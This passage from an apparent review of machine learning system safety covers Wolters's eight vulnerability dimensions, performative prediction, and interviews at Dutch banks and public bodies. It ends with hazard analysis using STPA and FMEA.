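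Wolters grouped the vulnerabilities into eight dimensions using grounded theory, a social research method in which the researcher draws categories from the material, checks them against the rest of it and revises them. The dimensions are misspecification, machine error, interpretation, behaviour, adaptation, dynamic change, downstream impact and accountability. Changes in incoming data and changes in regulation, for instance, both fall under *dynamic change*, because either can make a system unsuited to its surroundings. Wolters then used the dimensions in interviews with 18 people.

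### What the dimensions cover

*Misspecification* means mistakes or gaps in the description of what the whole system should do, including the people and procedures around the model. The people involved may never have agreed on the system's purpose, or they may have agreed but written down the wrong thing. One such vulnerability is choosing machine learning for a problem it doesn't suit, which is the solutionism trap. Another is function creep, using a tool for more than its original purpose, which can lead a team into the portability trap. Wolters cites Nancy Leveson's view that flawed requirements, especially incomplete ones, cause most errors in operational software.

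*Machine error* covers wrong outputs and bias, where errors fall disproportionately on some groups. The choice of threshold is one source of both. If a bank lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 to catch more launderers, it will also flag more innocent customers, and it cannot determine from the data how many false alarms are acceptable for each launderer caught. If honest importers often score between 0.7 and 0.8 while honest pensioners score below 0.5, all the new false alarms will fall on importers.

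*Interpretation* concerns the step from output to decision. People may misunderstand a score or rely on it too much, and two professionals may judge the same case differently, which Wolters calls noise. Noise also occurs without a model, and a well-designed model may reduce it. Developers often add a second model, an explainer, to give reasons for the first model's outputs. Wolters cites an objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that if an explainer is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of its explanations are wrong. Rudin adds that simple, readable models often do about as well as opaque ones on structured data with meaningful features, so the opacity may be unnecessary.

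*Adaptation* occurs when staff find their own ways to cope with the work. Deeploy's software lets an expert accept or overrule each prediction, and developers can use the corrections to improve the model. Wolters points out that an overworked expert may accept every prediction, so the data scientists see a model that seems to need no correction. She has the same worry about requiring manual approval of each new version, since someone in a hurry can approve it without checking.

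*Dynamic change* includes both data shift and concept drift, which call for different checks. A bank can detect data shift, a change in the inputs, by comparing this month's inputs with last year's. If launderers switch to small domestic payments, which is concept drift, the bank may not notice until investigators find out who was laundering money.

*Downstream impact* arises because the output of one process becomes the input of another. The problem may begin before a model exists. In a *data cascade*, a team neglects data quality at the start, and the effects build up but surface only after release, when the team may have to collect the data again.

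*Accountability* is missing when nobody can say who answers for an outcome, or when nobody can reconstruct how it came about. Wolters describes research in which the software acts as a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions. Data scientists and users may each think the other group is responsible. Nobody can trace a bad decision unless the organisation has kept the input and recorded which version of the model processed it. But assigning blame too eagerly can backfire, because staff who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about weak points.

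### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The remaining dimension, *behaviour*, covers changes in how people act because a model is in use. Launderers may learn to avoid whatever raises their score, and analysts may start to pursue whatever the software measures. This dimension is also called *performative behaviour*, because researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

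Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put the idea into mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, each example Z comes from a fixed distribution D, and training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss ℓ(Z; θ), a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model in use. The quantity to minimise, the performative risk, becomes:

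PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

E stands for the average. The settings θ now determine both the predictions and the data on which those predictions are tested.

Suppose a bank lends to a group of similar people and uses a model to predict the probability, θ, that a borrower will default. The bank charges more interest when θ is higher, which makes loans harder to repay, so the true default rate is 0.10 + 0.5θ. Before the bank used predictions, 10% of borrowers defaulted, and a model trained on those loans predicts 10%. The bank raises its interest rate accordingly, and 15% default. Its monitoring software detects that the model is predicting too few defaults and starts retraining. The new model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After the next round 18.75% default, and with further retraining the rate approaches 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

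Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, since retraining it on the data it brings about no longer changes it. They prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function is mathematically well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, each extra percentage point in the prediction adds half a point to the default rate, so each retraining changes the prediction less than the one before. If it added more than one point, the changes would grow.

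A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. With squared error as the loss, the stable prediction of 20% has an average loss of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If the model predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default, for an average loss of 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. This prediction is wrong about one borrower in ten, but it leads to cheaper loans and half as many defaults. The bank's monitoring would show no problem at 20%, because the predictions match the outcomes. To discover its own effect on defaults, the bank would have to charge some borrowers the ordinary rate regardless of the model and compare their defaults. The formula doesn't remove this difficulty, because in practice the bank can't know D(θ) without observing how people respond.

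Wolters places a related problem, the *runaway feedback loop*, under dynamic change. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police have recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day they patrol the district with more recorded crime and record one crime there. After 30 days, the records contain 41 crimes in the first district and still 10 in the second. A model retrained on these records will send the police back to the first district. Unlike in the loan example, where the prediction changes how many people default, the amount of crime here can stay the same while only the records change.

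### One failure, several dimensions

Wolters says that a vulnerability may arise in several of these dimensions. In the opening example of the tea importer, the bank's renumbering of its business codes is a dynamic change. It went unnoticed because of a misspecification, since nobody had required the IT department to give notice. The model's high score is a machine error, and the analyst's uncritical acceptance of it is a problem of interpretation. The copied flag that later affects the importer's loan is a downstream impact, and accountability fails if she has nobody to complain to.

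Each label suggests a different repair, so applying all of them is useful. But the dimensions overlap, so they are unsuitable for counting. If investigators gave one incident six labels and another only one, a table of labels would give the first six times the weight. The dimensions also differ in kind. Misspecification is a cause, machine error is an event that may have many causes, and downstream impact is partly a consequence of the others.

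Wolters arranges the dimensions by the steps of a decision rather than by lifecycle stage, so the stages in the following table are inferred from how each mechanism works.

| Dimension | Where the weakness usually enters | Where it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The decision to build the application | Deployment, when staff first try to use it |
| Machine error | The experimental stage, through data, labels and threshold | Release tests, if the test cases resemble real ones; otherwise operation |
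| Interpretation | Deployment, when engineers design the screen and managers plan staff training | Operation, in individual decisions |
| Performative behaviour | The start of operation | Later in operation, once people have responded |
| Adaptation | Operation, as staff cope with their workload | A close look at how staff work, since the software's own records may look normal |
| Dynamic change | Operation, often in another department or outside the organisation | Monitoring, or much later when true outcomes become known |
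| Downstream impact | Data collection, or whenever someone connects another process to the output | Another process, department or organisation |
| Accountability | The decision to build, if nobody assigns responsibility | The first complaint or investigation |

Machine error is the only dimension in the table that an automated release test is likely to reveal.

### Other ways to divide the lifecycle

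Harini Suresh and John Guttag take a different approach in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), which is among Wolters's 24 sources. They follow the making of a model step by step and name seven points at which harm can enter:

- *Historical bias*: the data are accurate, but they describe a world with injustices that the model will reproduce.
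- *Representation bias*: the data include too few examples of some part of the population.
- *Measurement bias*: the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters.
- *Aggregation bias*: one model serves groups for which the same input means different things.
- *Learning bias*: choices made in training, such as what to optimise, widen differences in performance between groups.
- *Evaluation bias*: the test cases do not represent the people on whom the organisation will use the model.
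- *Deployment bias*: people use the model for something other than the problem it was meant to solve.

This list is more precise than Wolters's about what can go wrong with data. In the bank, the label "worth investigating" records what earlier analysts decided, not who laundered money. If those analysts were especially suspicious of one nationality, the bank has measurement bias, and collecting more examples of the same kind will not help. More examples would help if the problem were representation bias. Wolters's entry on the reproduction of past disparities doesn't separate the two. But six of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources enter before anyone uses the model. The seventh, deployment bias, has to cover almost everything users do, and the list has no separate category for changes in the world after release or for customers with nowhere to complain.

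*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) separates risks by their place in a chain of causes. First-order risks are the ways a machine learning component can fail because of choices people make when conceiving, designing and implementing it. Second-order risks are the effects of those failures on the world, such as discrimination or environmental damage. The distinction addresses a weakness in older work on software. Tan and colleagues note that one established list of twelve software risks included only one that concerned users, society or the environment, and that nearly all the risks in another list of 64 were threats to the project itself.

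Their account of *application risk*, the risk that comes from the intended use, explains much of why the same flaw can be harmless in one place and serious in another. A slightly inaccurate essay grader does little damage on homework that doesn't count towards a grade, but if a country uses it for national exams, a student may lose a university place. A cleaning robot can fail in more ways in a park than in an apartment because it faces more kinds of weather and terrain. In their account, application risk also depends on the scale of deployment, the presence of protected groups, and any increase in an organisation's power over the people affected.

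Tan and colleagues say that a team can safely disregard a second-order risk if the system isn't vulnerable to the first-order risk that would cause it. This saves work, but it is only safe if the team has found every first-order risk. In the earlier example, judges overruled a risk score for one group and not the other, although the score itself treated both groups alike. A team that looked for the cause only in how the score was made might have disregarded the risk of discrimination.

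*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, organises weaknesses by the engineering shortcuts behind them. Technical debt is a metaphor for the later problems caused by a solution that was good enough at the time. Tukur and colleagues identify 31 types of debt from 60 studies and connect them to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns. One type is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. This is downstream impact from an engineer's perspective. The taxonomy's seven classes cover data and libraries, models and code, algorithms, architecture, operation, documentation and communication, and testing. No class is specifically about the person who acts on the output, but the review covers attackers, who are missing from Wolters's list.

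The older lists do not fully fit generative models and agents. Wolters completed her thesis in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and several of her vulnerabilities assume that a person reads a prediction and then decides. If a software agent sends the email or moves the money itself, there may be no interpretation step at which anyone could catch a mistake. Tukur and colleagues cover AI-enabled systems in general. Their comparison of earlier research includes only one work on large language models, by Menshawy and colleagues (2024), which draws on practical experience and is not a systematic review.

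### How far to trust the lists

A reviewer can find only what someone has published, and how Tan and colleagues built their framework suggests how much this leaves out. They began with existing lists of harms and software risks and with the machine learning literature. They identified application, misapplication and control risks, which are among the risks most closely tied to use, only after adding news reports of incidents and their own professional experience. Tukur and colleagues gave priority to peer-reviewed journals and conferences, where a small failure in a company's back office is unlikely to appear. Wolters acknowledges that she cannot guarantee she found every important vulnerability, and she expects particular settings to produce others.

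A reviewer's choice of sources also shapes the resulting list. None of Wolters's 24 sources is mainly about security, and none of her 24 vulnerabilities requires an attacker. Four of the sources have an author who sat on her graduation committee. This is normal for a thesis, since supervisors recommend what they know, but a student in a security department would probably have produced a noticeably different list.

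The number of entries depends on how finely the reviewer divides them, so it doesn't measure how many weaknesses exist. Five of the 24 vulnerabilities concern opaque models and their explanations, while a single entry, deployment bias, covers people who trust a model too much, people who ignore it and people who use it to confirm what they already thought. Reviews of technical debt differ in the same way. Tukur and colleagues found more types of debt in 60 studies than the 18 they say an earlier review found in 100, although the earlier review dealt with platforms for AI competitions.

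The lists also don't show how often each weakness occurs or how much harm it does. Tukur and colleagues set out to report which types of debt the literature mentions most, but counting mentions measures researchers' attention. A public scandal about a biased model may lead to dozens of papers, while a bank that quietly corrects a renumbered database leads to none. A manager with time to fix only three weaknesses therefore can't choose them by how many papers mention each one.

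Reviewers can also repeat causal claims without testing them. Wolters mentions that the COMPAS risk score wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants, and attributes this to historical discrimination in the training data. That may be part of the explanation, but a difference in recorded reoffending between the groups can also produce such a gap, whatever data the developers used, as the earlier screening example suggests. A team that relied on Wolters's explanation might clean its data and still find the gap.

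Finally, Wolters limited her framework to the decision process that the model joins. In her example, an employer introduces machine learning and then dismisses half a department, which could create new vulnerabilities that the framework would not cover. She had limited time, and the literature she found did not cover such wider effects either. None of the 24 entries is devoted to organisational culture, outside supervision or political motives for adopting a system, although one of her guidelines is that organisations should establish a safe culture and adequate management.

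## Interviews: what people who build, use and oversee the systems report

People who work in a bank's back office can describe small failures that rarely appear in journals. In December 2021 and January 2022, Wolters interviewed 18 professionals to find out whether her eight dimensions matched their experience. Eleven worked at or for two Dutch banks, and the other seven represented regulators and civil society organisations.

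### Two banks and eleven employees

Bank A looks for money laundering and terrorist financing, much like the invented bank in the tea importer example. Its fixed rules raised so many false alerts that its data scientists built two models. One predicts which of those alerts deserve an investigation, and the other looks for suspicious behaviour that the rules miss. Analysts investigate the cases the models flag and decide whether another department should review the customer.

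Bank B uses its model to choose who receives an email about investing. Previously, the bank emailed every private customer without an investment account a few times a year. The model, built by a consultancy, estimates how likely each customer is to start investing, and an analyst forwards the names of those who score above a threshold to the emailing software. The worst errors the staff could think of were emailing someone repeatedly and emailing someone who had opted out.

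Bank A had several data science teams, while Bank B had a small marketing data team that was using its first model. At each bank, Wolters interviewed only one person who worked directly with the model's output. The one at Bank A had also helped introduce the models into the analysts' work, and so probably understood them better than most colleagues. Wolters interviewed no customers and relied on the civil society organisations to speak for citizens.

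### Strict checks on the model and few on its surroundings

At Bank A, data scientists need approval on matters such as law, privacy, risk and ethics before they can release a model. A second data scientist reads every piece of code, and an independent team validates the model. The models run monthly. Before analysts see the results, the data scientists check whether performance still resembles what they saw in training and whether the inputs have shifted. Each model is valid for a limited period, after which it needs extensive checks or replacement.

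The IT department owns the source data and can change it without going through the same checks. The manager of data science said that their team therefore had to keep in constant touch with IT. The team also monitors the distribution of each input, the number of alerts and the share of alerts that turn out false. This should catch a large shift but could miss some changes. For example, if IT swapped the codes of two equally common kinds of business, each code would appear as often as before.

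This account comes from the people the changes inconvenience. The interviewees included a data engineer, but Wolters describes none of them as an owner of the source data, and the IT department may have had its own checks. However, the analyst at Bank B independently complained that other departments did not always announce changes to data. Bank B also had no continuous monitoring that might have revealed these changes, and it depended on the consultancy to adjust the model.

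Bank A had recently released a third model without testing it in the case management software that analysts use. When the first real alerts arrived, some contained no transactions, and some of the facts the model relied on were not visible in the customer's account. The analysts were still using this version at the time of the interview. The bank's long list of checks had not covered this problem, because a validation team can confirm that a model's code is correct without discovering that another program fails to display the model's inputs.

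Analysts had also joined the original project late. The data scientists had described the model's inputs, or features, in such technical language that the analysts had to write their own translation before they could use them. The analyst thought involving a colleague from the start would have avoided this. The consultancy at Bank B had chosen a fairly simple model so that the staff could understand it. But the software gave the analyst only a list of customer numbers, which made it hard to see why the model had picked those people.

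Late involvement of this kind also occurs outside banks. *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment* draws on 11 interviews with practitioners in the Dutch public sector. It found that policymakers, civil servants and subject experts were less involved than developers throughout a system's life.

Some faults were in the systems themselves. The first version of Bank B's model relied too heavily on one feature. The consultancy noticed only after release because it had just eighteen months of data and had used most of it for training, which left too few unusual cases for testing. At Bank A, the lead data scientist said the team had set no specific performance requirements before building the models. The bank also accepted more false alarms to miss fewer criminals. Its staff described false alarms as wasted work, and Wolters noticed that nobody mentioned investigating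 innocent customers as a problem.

### Looking for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity

Bank A's data scientists wanted to know whether apparently neutral features were proxies for gender, age, ethnicity or origin. The bank's privacy office forbade them to test for ethnicity and origin, because both are sensitive personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The bank could not find out whether its model wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often than another. Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 innocent customers, and 1,000 of the 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. The model may have flagged 2% of each group, or it may have flagged 100 people in the minority (10%) and 100 in the majority (about 1%). The total is 200 in both cases, so the bank can tell them apart only if it knows, or can estimate, which customers belong to the minority.

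Bank B avoided the question by leaving gender out of its model, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The consultancy's engineer said the team chose what to exclude by intuition. Other features may still contain some of the same information about ethnicity, and a team that collects no data on ethnicity cannot check whether they do.

Wolters presents this as a paradox of privacy law, but the problem may depend partly on how a bank reads the law. Another privacy office might have accepted a test with a clear justification and tight limits on who could see the data. A better list of vulnerabilities would not have helped the data scientists, because they had already thought of the right test but could not run it.

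### The person who checks the output

The representative of the Dutch Data Protection Authority pointed out that the GDPR requires human intervention in automated decisions that significantly affect someone. At Bank A, analysts do this. Their screen shows the three features that contributed most to the model's output, along with the most important transactions, and new users receive training and written instructions. The analyst could understand the output with the help of the translation document, but thought colleagues were now more likely to interpret the same case differently because there was much more to interpret than under the old rules.

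Every two weeks, the bank checks up to three of each analyst's reports to see whether the analyst identified the risks and took the right next steps. The manager of data science said nobody evaluated how the analysts and the models worked together. A reviewer can tell from a finished report whether its reasoning is sound, but usually not whether the analyst would have reached the same conclusion without the model. To find out, the bank could ask analysts to assess some alerts without seeing the model's output.

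The human check at Bank B was unplanned. The bank's marketing intelligence manager explained that an analyst became part of the process because two technical systems could not exchange data. Colleagues nevertheless came to see the analyst as a safeguard, and the marketer thought his work made mistakes less likely. The analyst agreed that his checks mattered but said he lacked the tools and guidance to do them properly. He looked at a few standard points, such as whether a customer had opted out, and otherwise trusted the model. Nobody measured how many errors he caught, so neither he nor the marketer could support their opinion with figures.

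Representatives of Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, said that many organisations use a human in the loop to allay concerns about machine learning without giving that person what they need. A machine learning engineer at Bank A said that the steps after the model affect the quality of the final decision more than the model does. This is a practitioner's opinion, and the earlier screening example suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere.

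### What hardly came up

Performative behaviour, in which a prediction changes what people do, hardly came up in the bank interviews. Nobody on the email project mentioned it. The only relevant remark at Bank A came from the data science manager, who recalled analysts saying they could not or did not want to work with the models' output. This seems closer to ordinary reluctance to use a new tool.

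Wolters suggests that the staff may have been unaware of the issue, or that it may have mattered less in these applications. The representative of the Dutch central bank, DNB, favoured the first explanation, calling the issue very relevant but neglected, and worried that launderers who learned how a model worked could evade it. Amnesty's representative thought that banks could at least disclose their use of characteristics such as nationality, age, postcode and salary, since people cannot change these to escape detection. This is true of age, but people can change their postcode by moving house and their salary by changing jobs.

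In the email project, lack of awareness seems the better explanation. The bank sends the emails to get people to invest, so using the model is supposed to change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers invest after receiving an email, and 30 of them would have done so anyway. If the bank counts all 50 as successes, it will overestimate the effect of the campaign. It could avoid this by withholding the email from a random group of similar customers and comparing the results. The mistake would probably do little harm here. Evasion by launderers would be more serious, but Bank A's staff could easily fail to notice it, so their not mentioning it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

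Adaptation, or how staff adjust to a system, also received little attention, though there were some examples. Bank A's analyst described a whole new way of working that took intensive feedback sessions with the data scientists to establish. Staff at the bank made little use of other models that went into production, because they did not trust them or because nobody had prepared for the change in their work. At Bank B, the analyst could adjust the threshold for sending emails, but was told not to do so too often because frequent changes would make the system hard to evaluate.

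No interviewee clearly described a quiet workaround, such as an overloaded analyst approving alerts without reading them. It may be that nobody did this, but people also have good reasons not to tell an interviewer about shortcuts, especially when their employer might read the results. An observer who spent a few weeks beside the analysts would be more likely to find out.

Interviewees' reports also depended on their position. Four of the five civil society representatives had never come across a case of dynamic change, while the bank staff knew of several. The fall in share prices in March 2020, for example, was unlike anything in the training data of Bank B's model and made its output unreliable. People outside the banks were more likely to know about harm to citizens. A representative of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a Dutch civil rights organisation, described how a third party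 had combined two sets of records about working hours to find fraud. Only one set included preparation time, and the mismatch led to false accusations. Someone who worked 30 hours on site and prepared for 6, for instance, could appear to have invented 6 hours.

### Seven challenges and ten guidelines

Wolters went through the interviews a second time, looking for recurring problems without starting from the eight dimensions. She found seven challenges, which the table lists with examples.

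| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting the system boundary | Bank A brought in its analysts only when the model was ready for testing |
| Dealing with weaknesses that emerge in use | Bank A improves its models with analysts' feedback, which may contain the analysts' own biases |
| Introducing a human decision-maker | Bank A had a framework for approving models but no guidance on designing the steps between output and decision |
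| Recognising the importance of data | DNB's representative thought data management at least as important as model development, but much less discussed |
| Developing knowledge and communication | Specialists often leave Bank A, so its staff document the models extensively in case nobody who understands them remains |
| Providing transparency | Civil society organisations often learn about a system only after it has harmed someone |
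| Interpreting regulation | A privacy officer wanted more guidance from outside authorities on machine learning |

She then wrote ten guidelines for organisations:

1. Set up a team from several disciplines at the beginning.
2. Have that team define the system boundary.
3. Identify and reduce vulnerabilities while specifying the system.
4. Write a first specification of the whole sociotechnical system before experimenting with models.
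5. Give the various stakeholders ways to provide feedback during development and operation.
6. Specify how to monitor and evaluate the whole system in operation.
7. Verify and validate the whole system before putting it into use.
8. Make the system transparent.
9. Build knowledge and communication among the people involved.
10. Establish a safe culture and adequate management.

Several guidelines address problems that occurred at the banks. If Bank A had followed the first, an analyst could have objected to the technical descriptions before the data scientists finished the model. If it had followed the seventh, somebody would probably have noticed the alerts without transactions before release. But Wolters did not test the guidelines. She ended the project with a first version and recommended that others try it on real applications, so her work does not show how much the guidelines would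 cost or how many problems they would prevent.

Bank B's experience suggests that following some of the guidelines does not lead an organisation to follow the rest. The consultancy consulted the manager, analyst and marketer before it built anything, and ran the model in the background for a while before the bank relied on it. After release, the bank regularly reviewed its commercial results but not the model or the analyst's work. Bank A had much stronger checks on its models but consulted its analysts late. Two banks are too few to show whether either pattern is typical.

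How Wolters found interviewees may also have affected her results. She was an intern at the software company Deeploy, and her supervisor there helped connect her with people to interview. Organisations that such a company knows are likely to take managing models more seriously than most, and banks face unusually strict regulation, so other employers may have worse problems. Wolters says Deeploy's product can fully or partly support five of the ten guidelines. This is a possible conflict of interest, although she also warns that the software is not enough and that the other five guidelines require more organisational effort.

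### Public bodies and their supervisors

In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) extended this research to government. They interviewed 12 professionals from ten Dutch public organisations. Six worked for bodies that use machine learning and six for agencies that supervise its use. The researchers stopped when new interviews added little. They sorted the risk factors interviewees mentioned into five groups: organisational complexity, an underdeveloped safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithm quality, and system complexity.

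In one case of organisational complexity, similar to that of the mismatched working hours, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one organisation interpreted data differently from the organisation that had issued them. This continued until the organisations met and discovered the difference. Shared responsibility also caused problems within organisations. One supervisor observed that people who know others are also responsible tend to assume that everything will be all right, and the others may assume the same.

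On safety culture, several interviewees criticised checklists for encouraging staff to tick boxes instead of thinking about risks. Others described a fear of publicity. At one organisation, a mistake had caused a political uproar that still made it hard to develop algorithms openly four years later. Wolters's eighth guideline may therefore have a drawback, because an organisation that expects punishment for openness may hide its mistakes, and others then cannot learn from them. Delfos and colleagues accept that transparency matters in a democracy, but want it combined with a culture in which people can admit errors.

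People in six of the 11 interviews (one had two participants) said that the civil servants who use a model's output lack knowledge. The interviewees were data scientists, managers, a researcher and an adviser. None of them held such a job, so they were describing other people's shortcomings. The researchers are wary of this explanation. They point out that nobody can meaningfully say an operator knows too little without first working out what the job requires, and that the working environment usually explains more than the operator's abilities do. Interviewees also criticised managers for wanting machine learning because it was fashionable.

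The interviewees disagreed about how much the model itself contributes to problems. One supervisor doubted that things often go wrong in the technical details, but most thought that biased data or poor predictions could lead to hazards. Some had seen models that left out important variables, and one described an organisation that used a model despite its very low accuracy. A data scientist remarked that nobody can test an algorithm for sexism without data on gender, the same problem that Bank A had with ethnicity.

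Delfos and colleagues then looked for ideas that are central to system safety but were missing from the interviews or received little emphasis. They identified four:

- *Explicit safety goals and constraints.* A railway can prevent a train from moving while a door is open, but first somebody has to decide that passengers falling out is an accident to prevent.
- *Organisational causes in the design.* Interviewees knew that such causes existed, but they still treated biased data as something to correct in the model.
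- *A control structure.* This would specify which limits each level, from legislators to operators, imposes on the level below.
- *Migration towards higher risk.* When nothing goes wrong for a long time, pressure to save money may lead people to relax the safeguards that kept the system safe.

The professionals had probably not overlooked all of this. The interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, but not about control structures or migration by name. One data scientist described how hard it is to stay critical of a system that has worked for years. A supervisor expected that organisations would hire cheaper staff to check a model that seemed to work, and gradually lose the skill to do the job without it. Both remarks describe migration towards higher risk fairly well, without using the term.

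The researchers' treatment of such silences is also a problem, because silence could never count against systems theory. They count remarks that fit the theory as support for it, and when interviewees do not mention a part of the theory, they conclude that that part deserves more attention. A remark that contradicted the theory could still count against it. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning cannot show that systems theory is the best or only way to look at these systems.

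The bank interviews have a similar weakness, because Wolters began her first analysis by using the eight dimensions as labels for what people said. The interviews could illustrate the dimensions but were unlikely to reveal that any of them was wrong. The two projects are also not fully independent, since Roel Dobbe supervised hers and co-authored the public sector paper. A stricter test would be to give the transcripts to people who know neither framework and see whether they arrive at similar groups. Wolters came closer to this when she identified the seven challenges, because she did not start from fixed labels, but she already knew the dimensions.

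## Hazard analysis: tracing how a whole system can fail

Hazard analysts try to find the problems that interviews miss because the people interviewed haven't noticed them. They draw the whole system, go through the decisions that people and software make in it, and ask how each decision could lead to harm, even if it never has. The Dutch public sector professionals whom Delfos and colleagues interviewed seldom mentioned safety constraints or control structures. These ideas come from STAMP, the accident theory of system safety, and are central to STPA, its method of hazard analysis.

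### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. Moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts, and the fragments injure someone. An engineer can prevent the accident by breaking the chain, for instance with a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank.

Chains like this describe simple machinery well, but *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives examples of accidents in which no part failed. The Mars Polar Lander slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to turn off when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded in the air. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software turned off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

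In a less dramatic case, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals do not break in the real aircraft. An aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have retrained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but neither would have supplied the missing cue.

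STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) therefore treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller must keep the process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. To do this, it needs a reasonably accurate picture of the process, which Leveson and Thomas call a *process model*. A pilot holds this model in her head, and a program holds it as stored values. If the process model is wrong, an accident can happen even when no equipment has failed. In the tea importer example, the team that ran the bank's model still thought a code meant currency dealers after the IT department had reassigned it to tea importers.

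Leveson and Thomas count design features, working procedures, insurance, laws and culture as forms of control. This definition is so broad that an investigator can describe almost any accident as a failure of control once it has happened, which makes STAMP hard to refute as a theory. A better test is whether it helps analysts find problems beforehand that they would otherwise have missed.

### The four steps of STPA

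An analysis begins with losses, which the stakeholders choose. The bank's managers might name money laundering, and its customers might name unpaid wages and rent. The team then decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear power station can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind that would carry it to a city, so the release is a hazard and the wind is part of the environment. This is a fairly practical way to decide how much context to include, although the result depends on who does the analysis, because a bank can change how many people work in its back office but its software supplier cannot.

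Each hazard has to be a state of the whole system that somebody could prevent, such as "The bank restricts accounts based on data it misreads." "The clerk is distracted" would not count, because distraction is only one possible cause, and a team that listed it at this stage might overlook the others. The team then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, here that the bank must not restrict accounts based on misread data. A second constraint covers what should happen if the bank does so anyway, for example that staff must notice the mistake and lift the restriction before the customer's next payments are due.

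The team next draws the control structure, with those in authority at the top. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. In the bank, a manager sets targets for the analyst, the analyst restricts or releases accounts, and figures on closed alerts go back to the manager. The drawing alone can reveal a gap. If no arrow leads from the customer back to the analyst, for example, the analyst may never learn that a restriction was a mistake. A downward arrow shows that someone can give an instruction, but the instruction may still be ignored.

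In the third step, the team examines each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. In the table, the aircraft examples are theirs and the bank examples are invented.

| Type | An aircraft's automatic brake | A bank analyst's power to restrict an account |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | The brake does not engage after landing, although the crew has armed it | The analyst leaves an account open while a launderer is using it |
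| Providing the action | The brake engages during a normal takeoff, or too weakly after landing | The analyst restricts an innocent customer's account because of a misread code |
| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake engages too long after touchdown | The analyst restricts the account after the launderer has moved the money |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed enough to taxi | The restriction continues after a review has cleared the customer |

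Every entry has to include the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because engineers would leave out an action that was always unsafe. Braking, for example, is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff. The handbook describes the four types as "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe control action will fit one of them, though a team may still fail to think of some. The bank's column shows that both restricting an account and not restricting it can be unsafe, but the method does not help the bank decide how many innocent customers it is acceptable to inconvenience for each launderer it stops.

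The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad or outdated rule, or received a harmful instruction from another controller. Often its process model is wrong because feedback was missing, late or incorrect, or because the controller misread it. On a wet runway, for example, an aircraft's wheels can skim over the water and turn too slowly, so the brake software wrongly registers the aircraft as still in the air and does not brake. The team must also consider correct actions that have no effect, as when an analyst releases an account but the payment system never receives the instruction.

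STPA is a worst-case method. An analyst who finds that the brake software could fail to brake must keep that failure in the analysis even if the pilots can brake by hand, because they might not react in time. Likewise, a team analyzing a machine learning system must keep an unsafe output in the analysis even if a person checks the outputs, and must ask separately how that check could fail.

### Starting from parts instead

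Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is an older and better-known method. A team lists the parts of a system, works out how each could fail, and traces the effects. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) classes it as a technique for improving reliability, whereas STPA is meant to find unsafe states of a whole system.

FMEA suits parts that fail independently and at a stable rate. Suppose a bank's database is down on 2% of days and its model server on 1%. If the two fail independently, at least one will be down on about 3% of days (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), and the bank can decide whether to pay for a backup. The renumbering of business codes has no such rate because it happens when an IT manager decides on it. Neither the database nor the model server fails when the codes change. Even for hardware, estimates of failure rates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft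 battery whose manufacturer expected one venting cell in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

A thoughtful team could still find the renumbering with FMEA, by listing "an input changes its meaning" as a failure mode of the data supply. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) cites researchers who have used FMEA to examine unfairness in machine learning and have proposed "social failure modes". The methods differ mainly in what they prompt people to consider. With FMEA, the team has to think of the IT department before it can list the failure. STPA prompts the team to ask who controls the database and who tells whom about changes, and these questions lead it to the IT department.

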